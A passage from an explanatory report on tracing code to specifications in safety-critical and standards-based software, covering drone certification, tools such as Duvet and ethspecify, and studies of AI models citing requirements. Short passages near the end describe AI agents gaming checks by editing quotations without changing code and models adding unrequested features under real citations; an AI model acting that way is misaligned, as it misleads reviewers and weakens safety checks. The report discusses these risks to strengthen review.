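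The engineers then built a model in Simulink, a modelling program, and Embedded Coder generated separate C files for each component from it. They hand-wrote the code that connects the components, including data exchange and timing. They documented every manual adjustment and linked it to the low-level requirements and the architecture. A database called TBmanager connected the functions in the code to all three layers of requirements, so a reviewer could look up why any function was there.

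Experts reviewed the generated code as well as the handwritten code, and tools checked both against MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for safety-critical C programs. The first scan found several violations of required rules, even though Embedded Coder is meant to follow MISRA C. The team corrected them over several rounds. Such corrections are best made in the model or the generator's settings, because the generator will overwrite any edits to its output the next time it runs.

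The tools also scored how easy the code was to understand, maintain and test. Most files scored very well on maintenance and testing, but some were harder to understand. Zrelli and colleagues note that this did not affect compliance or function. It could still slow down anyone reading those files.

An early set of simulated flights exercised only 62% of the statements and 39% of the decision outcomes in the file that chooses manoeuvres. Level B requires 100% for both, or an explanation for whatever remains. Part of the gap came from support functions that Simulink had added, such as `rtIsNaNF`, which checks whether a value is a valid number. Such functions are hard to trace because no requirement for the drone mentions them. For each one, engineers have to add a requirement and a test, show that the function can never run in flight, or remove it. Measuring coverage can therefore also reveal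 code that nobody requested, which matters for AI systems that add features of their own. The team expected further tests to raise the coverage figures. All 44 of its later test cases passed.

The team also ran ESBMC on the code. ESBMC explored every path for all sensor values within set limits and found no errors such as overflows or division by zero. To rely on these results in a real certification, the manufacturer would have to qualify ESBMC or check them independently.

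At the end of the coding phase, TBmanager listed all nine objectives for verifying the code as fulfilled. One requires the output of integration to be complete and correct, and two concern configuration files, but the team had left both integration and the configuration files for later work. The entries may just mean "not applicable", since an earlier checklist marks "algorithms are accurate" as true with a comment that there are no algorithms. Either way, a certification official who looked only at the summary would wrongly think this work had been done.

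### What regulators have decided about AI-written code

As of early December 2026, neither the aviation authorities nor the standards committees appear to have published rules specifically for airborne code written by a language model. No public trial has taken such code through certification. DO-178C does not forbid AI-written code, so a manufacturer may have had some approved without announcing it.

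The closest official statement is a paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for a conference of aviation authorities in September. EASA (2026) suggests that AI tools may not need qualification if people or other means verify their output "fully and independently". If an organisation relies on the output without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level matching the risk. The paper does not mention code generation, but the same principle applies to conventional code generators.

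EASA does not explain what counts as independent. Under DO-178C, someone other than the author has to do the check, or a tool may do it if it is reliable enough. If one language model writes the code and another reviews it, both may be prone to the same errors, so the manufacturer would have to justify relying on the reviewing model. Human review avoids this problem but takes longer.

Most official work on AI concerns how to certify aircraft systems that contain AI, such as a camera that recognises runways, rather than code written by AI. This includes the concept paper that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June and ED-324, a standard in preparation that EUROCAE's *WG-114* describes. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) roadmap for AI safety also deals with AI in aircraft and their operation. The FAA notice *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers only the agency's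 own employees and contractors, and was due to lapse in March 2026.

The rules on tools will change slowly. EUROCAE's *WG-117* gives June 2029 as the target for a revised DO-330 and June 2030 for the revised supplement on models. Some guidance may come sooner. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027. RTCA (2026) reports that its members want papers on machine learning, one of which will probably cover linking high-level to low-level requirements. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) reports that ISO 22440, a draft standard on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The standard is not specific to aviation.

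*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) used an analysis tool to check code from five AI systems against the C++ version of the MISRA rules, a check that covers only one of the six properties reviewers must confirm. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, argue that accepting AI-written code with minimal review offers "no path to certification" for safety-critical systems. Their system uses a language model to write Java and then formally verifies the code, and they call the resulting evidence a step toward certification. Developers never have to read the formal models, so they rely on the system to translate the code correctly, and under DO-330 that reliance would be a reason to qualify the system.

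### Links and likeness in a review

Trace links solve the search problem from the infusion pump example. For version B, a correct list of links replaces up to 27 comparisons with eight lookups. The list also shows which functions to read again after a change, and it still works when the programmer has good reasons to use different names. Teams can keep it in a database, as Zrelli and colleagues did, or write the links as comments in the code.

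But a link records only that somebody believed two things belong together. If the air check is missing from version B, the list may still connect clause 7 to `systemReady` because whoever made it mistook `lineOk` for the air check. The database would then show every clause as covered. A reviewer has to read and understand the function to find the mistake, which is why DO-178C requires code review as well as links.

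That second step is easier when the code resembles the requirement. If the code uses the low-level requirement's names, a reviewer is more likely to notice a link to the wrong function. Reusing those names takes little work when the low-level requirements already name the components and inputs, as they do in the drone project. If an AI system writes the code, a person still needs to confirm the links, particularly if the same system created them, because a model that misreads a requirement may write the wrong code and then link it to that requirement based on the same misreading.

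## Marking in the code which clause it implements

Much software can't follow the structure of its specification. A network standard may explain how to close a connection in one chapter and how much data to send in another, but the program may need one function that uses both to decide whether to send the next packet. Programmers can still record, next to each piece of code, which clause it implements. Aircraft makers keep these trace links because certification requires them, and some other teams do so by choice.

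### Quotations that a tool can check

Amazon's engineers began marking code this way while writing s2n-quic, an open-source library for QUIC. QUIC is an encrypted protocol for carrying data over the internet and the foundation of HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol (AWS, *Introducing s2n-quic, a new open-source QUIC protocol implementation in Rust*). *Requirements Traceability for RFCs* (Bytheway, 2024) recounts that the engineers pasted sentences from the standard into code comments, which made the code easier to write, gave reviewers context and left a record for later. But the standard was still a draft, and whenever a new draft appeared, someone had to check by hand whether the quotations still matched.

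The engineers therefore wrote a tool called Duvet. According to AWS Labs, which publishes it, Duvet searches a specification for the keywords that internet standards use to mark requirements, such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY. It then scans the code for special comments that each name a section and quote a requirement from it, and matches the quotations with the specification's text. Duvet reads both internet standards and Markdown, a simple text format, so a company can use it with its own documents.

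Suppose the maker of the infusion pump keeps its rule in a file called `pump-rule.md`. In version B of the software, the air check shares the function `systemReady` with the battery check, and neither has the name that the rule uses. A programmer could mark the air check like this:

```
void systemReady(void) {
    if (batteryMinutes() < infusionMinutes()) addFailure(BATTERY);

    //= pump-rule.md#air
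    //# The pump MUST NOT start if the sensor finds a bubble in the line.
    if (bubbleInLine()) addFailure(AIR);
}
```

A test for the same requirement has the same two comment lines, with `//= type=test` between them. The table shows what happens to the requirement from the first report to a revision of the rule.

| Event | What Duvet reports about the requirement |
|---|---|
| Duvet reads the rule before anyone has marked any code | It has neither code nor a test |
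| The programmer adds the comment in `systemReady` | It has code but no test |
| A tester adds a marked test | It has both, with a link to each |
| The manufacturer changes "a bubble" to "a bubble above 50 microlitres" | The quotations no longer match the rule |

The report shows the specification in a web browser and links each requirement to the code, so a reviewer can start from the clauses. Such a report would have listed the comparison that Cloudflare's OAuth library was missing, unless someone had quoted the clause requiring it above the similar check at a later stage.

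Duvet also accepts comments that explain why a requirement has no code. A programmer can mark a requirement as planned work or as a deliberate exception, with a reason, which helps a reviewer tell whether the code was left out on purpose or overlooked.

To catch accidental changes to the links, a team can store a text file listing which requirements have code and tests. If a later edit deletes the air check and its comment, the new list differs from the stored one, and the automatic checks fail until someone approves the difference. But if the edit deletes only the line below the comment, the list stays the same, so comparing the lists doesn't reveal the deletion.

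Duvet's keyword search also misses requirements written in ordinary language. AWS Labs gives the example "It's really important that implementations validate untrusted input", which has no keyword, so someone has to notice it and register it as a requirement. Statutes and old manuals rarely use the keywords in this strict way, so a person or a model would have to compile most of the list of requirements.

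Bytheway credits Duvet with greatly reducing the time spent checking for changes and with reducing human error, but gives no figures. In addition to the links, Amazon tests s2n-quic against other companies' QUIC software and uses Kani, a tool that proves selected properties of the code, according to the project's developer guide.

### Ethereum's specification and its many clients

Ethereum, a blockchain network, deliberately has many implementations of one specification. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Specifications*, at least half a dozen independent programs, called clients, process the network's transactions. A fault in one client therefore affects only part of the network. But all clients must agree byte for byte on the result of every transaction, or the network splits.

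The specification for Ethereum's execution layer is a Python program. It replaced a document in dense mathematical notation that left room for interpretation. The program intentionally repeats logic so that a reader can follow the rules from top to bottom without jumping between files. Programmers normally avoid such repetition because they then have to maintain both copies.

Each upgrade to Ethereum's network rules, called a fork, has its own complete specification, made by copying the previous one and editing the copy. Readers can compare the two copies to see what changed, and no later fork can alter the rules of an earlier one. However, a correction that affects every fork has to be made in every copy.

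A client that copied this layout would be slow and tedious to maintain. If all the teams copied it, they might also make more of the same mistakes, which would defeat the purpose of having several clients. Teams therefore have to record separately which parts of the client implement which parts of the specification.

Ethereum's *ethspecify* is a tool for linking code to the parts of the specification it implements. Its examples come from the consensus layer, the part of Ethereum that decides which blocks of transactions to accept, whose specification also contains Python functions. Developers can put the specification's text in comments, as with Duvet, or in separate files. Each entry in these files contains the name and text of an item in the specification and the places in the client's code that implement it. In one example from Teku, a client written in Java, a definition with three fields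 corresponds to four Java files. A reviewer would have trouble discovering that from the names alone. However, the links lead only to whole files, so the reviewer still has to find the relevant lines.

The command `ethspecify check` lists every item that has no entry. If developers deliberately leave a feature out of a client, they add the feature's items to a list of exceptions, where a comment can give the reason.

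The Electra fork shows how the tool handles a change. Validators are participants who deposit Ethereum's currency, ether, and help to confirm blocks. One function decides whether a new validator may join the queue for activation, and Electra changed one of its conditions:

| Fork | Condition on the validator's balance |
|---|---|
| Before Electra | `validator.effective_balance == MAX_EFFECTIVE_BALANCE` |
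| Electra | `validator.effective_balance >= MIN_ACTIVATION_BALANCE` |

Both constants stand for 32 ether, but Electra allowed validators to have more. A client that kept the old `==` would reject a validator with 40 ether that other clients accept. Since the Electra version of the function counts as a new item, `ethspecify check` reports it as missing until a developer links it to code. The tool can also display the difference between the two versions, so the developer sees that one line has changed.

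It is easier to overlook a change that the authors make to an item while a fork is still in development. The developer enters the new version number and runs `ethspecify`, which replaces the old text in the entry with the new text. It also updates a short hash, the first eight characters of a fingerprint calculated from the text. Eight such characters allow

$$16^8 \approx 4.3 \text{ billion}$$

different values, so a changed text will almost never keep its old hash. But the entry still points to the same Java code, and the check passes whether or not anyone has updated that code. Somebody has to look at which entries changed and follow their links. Duvet makes a changed clause harder to ignore, because its report shows a mismatch until someone edits the quotation.

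### Browser developers copy the steps

Many web standards consist of numbered steps, so it is natural for browser developers to copy each step into a comment and put the code for it underneath. According to a copy of Ladybird's documentation hosted by Mintlify, every function that implements an operation from a web standard must have a link to the standard and comments matching its steps. In the documentation's example, the comment for the first step of fetching a resource gives a condition the request must meet, and the line below checks it.

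Boa, a JavaScript engine, also asks contributors to follow the standard's steps in their code where possible and to mark the steps in comments, partly to help reviewers. Servo, a browser engine, asks reviewers in its *Code Review* guide to compare changes with the specification and make sure there are enough links or mentions of steps. TimvdLippe proposed in *Add necessity to list all steps of a spec algorithm* that Servo's style guide also require contributors to list steps they have not yet implemented, with a TODO on the next line.

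A complete list of steps reveals omissions, much as the named functions do in version A of the pump software. The practice also keeps the standard's order, which Duvet doesn't require.

The comments need maintenance, however. Suppose a standard's editors insert a new step after step 2 of a 20-step algorithm. The old steps 3 to 20 each move down by one, so 18 comments now have the wrong number, although the code is still right. Comments that include the full text of the step are easier to repair, because a developer can search the standard for the wording.

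Readers also need to know which words come from the standard. Ladybird's developers used to mark their own notes and the standard's notes inconsistently. In 2025, they changed *LibWeb* to label their own notes `NB` and kept `NOTE` for the standard's, partly so that they could paste the standard's text unchanged.

Small edits to a quotation can hide a difference in behaviour. *qconnection 0.5.0*, a component of another QUIC library, has a comment quoting the QUIC standard's rule on replying to an unverified address. The standard limits the reply to three times the data received, but the comment says "N(three) times", a change that Duvet would have rejected. In the code, N is a setting that defaults to 3. A programmer could set it to 10, which the standard forbids but the altered comment seems to allow.

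### Requiring an AI system to cite clauses

Writing a link for every clause is tedious for people, but an AI system can do it while it writes the code. In June 2026, Subham Panda's *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* tested this with two models. Under a method called traceSDD, each requirement has a number such as REQ-003.1.2, and the model must cite one in a comment on every nontrivial line of code. Panda compared traceSDD with two other specification formats, Spec Kit and OpenSpec, and with the same specification used without citations. The models wrote each Python program three times in separate sessions.

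To test whether citations expose features that the specification did not ask for, Panda added extra functions, unneeded imports of other software, and needless optimisations to the code. None of these additions made the programs fail their tests. A script then reported any number cited in the code that did not exist in the specification.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 | 50 |
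| Programs written | 240 | 600 |
| Additions detected with citations | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Additions detected in the other three conditions | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms in correct programs | 0 of 60 | 0 of 150 |
| Similarity between sessions with citations (0 to 1) | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| Similarity with the same specification but no citations | 0.745 | 0.644 |

The detection rates are weak evidence of how well the method would work in practice, because the planted code cited invented numbers such as REQ-099.1.1, which are exactly what the script looks for. The other conditions scored zero because the script had no citations to read, so those results also follow from the design, like the zero for attribution in Garg's banking study. The script missed some additions because they carried no citation. Panda recommends a second check for uncited lines, which would close that gap.

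The script raised no false alarms in the 210 programs without planted faults, because the models never cited a requirement that didn't exist. This suggests that a model that adds a feature the specification doesn't ask for will probably leave out the citation or cite a real requirement, and the script can't detect either. For the pump, a model could write code that remembers a wristband scan for ten minutes and cite the patient clause for those lines. The clause is real and about the same subject, so only someone who compares the code with the clause will notice that the code weakens the requirement.

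Requiring citations also made the code vary more from one session to the next. The script removed all comments before measuring similarity, so the code itself must have changed. Panda attributes the variation to the models' changing choices about where to put the citations, which can't be the whole explanation. The effect was largest for easy tasks and not statistically significant for hard or large ones. This variation gives reviewers more to reread when a model regenerates a file after the specification changes. All the programs passed their functional tests, with or without citations. Nobody tested whether the citations helped a human reviewer.

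*AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) divides a task into smaller problems before any code is written and gives each one a permanent identifier, a goal, and a contract specifying its inputs, outputs and conditions. AI agents then write the code, and every function or other registered piece of code belongs to exactly one identifier. The system attaches the results of later checks and repairs to the same identifiers.

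In one example, a program calculates the cost of travel passes, and a seven-day pass that starts on day 1 must still cover day 7. The code that tracks the days is scattered over several places and shares a loop with the cost calculation. If the code drops day 1 too early, the record shows which pieces track the days, so the system can rewrite those pieces and leave the rest alone.

Huang and colleagues ran the system on 200 programming tasks and examined its records. On average, 97.25% of the entries for the smallest units had code, a contract, a source for their inputs and a check result. This figure measures only whether the fields were filled in. A language model judged the individual units, so a complete entry could still be wrong.

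In a separate experiment, they inserted one fault into each of 100 working programs. The system selected a region to repair in 93 cases, and manual inspection found that 88 of those regions included the faulty unit. The records therefore usually pointed to the right area. But the system repaired 85 faults, while two competing systems without such records repaired 86 and 87, so the records gave no visible advantage in automatic repair.

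The regions could also be less compact than they seemed. When the system repaired programs that had failed on their own, it worked on 22% of the units on average, but the successful repairs changed about 56% of the program's lines. A change that concerned only one or two identifiers could therefore still leave a reviewer with more than half of the program to read. The programs were short, and the proportion might be much lower in a large one.

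AuditCoder's identifiers link code to the AI system's own plan, so a team reviewing code against a published standard would also have to link the plan to the standard. Otherwise, if the plan omits a clause, every piece of code can have a complete record even though none of it implements that clause. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the records make human reviewers more accurate.

### A relevant quotation above incomplete code

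OpenSSL, a widely used security library, shows why somebody has to read the code beneath a quotation. In October 2024 its developers had a spreadsheet of the QUIC standard's MUST clauses, and nhorman (2024), in *QUIC*, opened a discussion of one that appeared to have no code implementing it. The clause says that certain programs, while closing a connection, may send at most three times as much data as they have received. Without a limit, an attacker could send small packets with a victim's return address and make a server flood the victim with large replies.

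The function that sends packets already had comments quoting the standard, including a closely related sentence that recommends limiting the rate of packets while a connection is closing. On 1 November nhorman read the function and concluded that it also met the stricter clause, because it sent at most one packet for each one received. A colleague, asked to check this, doubted that the library was safe in a different situation, when a server replies to a client whose address it hasn't verified.

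nhorman also noticed that the code counts packets, although the clause limits the amount of data. A large reply to a very small packet might therefore break the limit. The developers then disagreed about whether an exemption for clients also covered servers, and another colleague pointed out that a server's certificates alone could exceed the limit. They settled on verifying the address of every incoming client and closed the discussion in mid-November, but had to reopen it in December because of a further change.

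Duvet would have accepted the comment about the packet rate if the wording was exact. It would also have listed the stricter clause as having no code, as the spreadsheet did. But if someone had quoted that clause in the code on 1 November, when the function appeared to satisfy it, the warning would have disappeared. The next table separates the faults a tool can report from those that need a reader.

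| Fault | What a tool can report | What a reader has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| No code has a link to a clause | The clause, if it is on the list | Whether the code is missing or only the link |
| A comment misquotes the specification | The mismatch | Whether the code follows the real wording |
| The specification has changed | A quotation or hash that no longer matches | Whether the code has to change |
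| A link cites a clause that doesn't exist | The invalid number | Why the code is there |
| Code has no link | The line, if every line needs one | Whether anyone requested the feature |
| A requirement has no keyword | Nothing until someone registers it | Whether the text imposes a requirement |
| A genuine quotation stands above the wrong code | Nothing | Whether the code does what the clause requires |
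| A marked test doesn't test the clause | Nothing | Whether the test would fail if the code were wrong |

Empty tests are easy to create by accident. The sample test in AWS Labs' own guide contains only a TODO comment for the reader to replace. If a programmer left it that way, the test would pass and Duvet would list the requirement as tested. Before relying on a test, a reviewer can remove the code it is supposed to check and see whether the test fails. An AI agent could do this for every marked test.

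### Which is easier to maintain

Names are part of the program, so when a programmer moves `check_air` to another file, its name goes with it. A comment can stay behind, or end up above a different line after someone inserts code. Links also add text. Marking the code and one test for each of the pump's eight clauses takes 16 quotations, and changing a clause's wording means editing at least two of them.

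Quoting a clause in the code can help programmers notice a change to the specification that they would miss from a function's name alone. If the manufacturer makes the dose limit depend on the patient's weight, the name `check_dose` is still right, but a quotation of the old clause no longer matches the specification. Short identifiers take less space but usually lose this benefit. Eclipse S-CORE's *Traceability Tooling*, for example, lets programmers link code to a requirement by putting the requirement's identifier in a comment, but the identifier can stay the same when the requirement's wording changes. *Reqtraq* (2024), a tool for managing requirements, checks that references exist and that nobody has deleted the requirements above them, but a reworded requirement could pass both checks. A team that prefers identifiers can add a hash of the clause's text, as ethspecify does.

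AI agents can take over most of the editing, but an agent told to make the checks pass may paste the new dose clause over the old one and leave the code as it was. Duvet would then report no problem, although the program would still apply the old limit. A simple script could catch many such cases by listing every change that edits a quotation but not the code below it. Editors often reword a clause without changing its meaning, so a person would have to read the two versions and decide whether the code needs to change.

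Where the code can reasonably keep the specification's names and order, reviewers can find the right function without most of this marking, and a team might quote only the clauses that change often or would be dangerous to miss. Version B needs a link for every clause.
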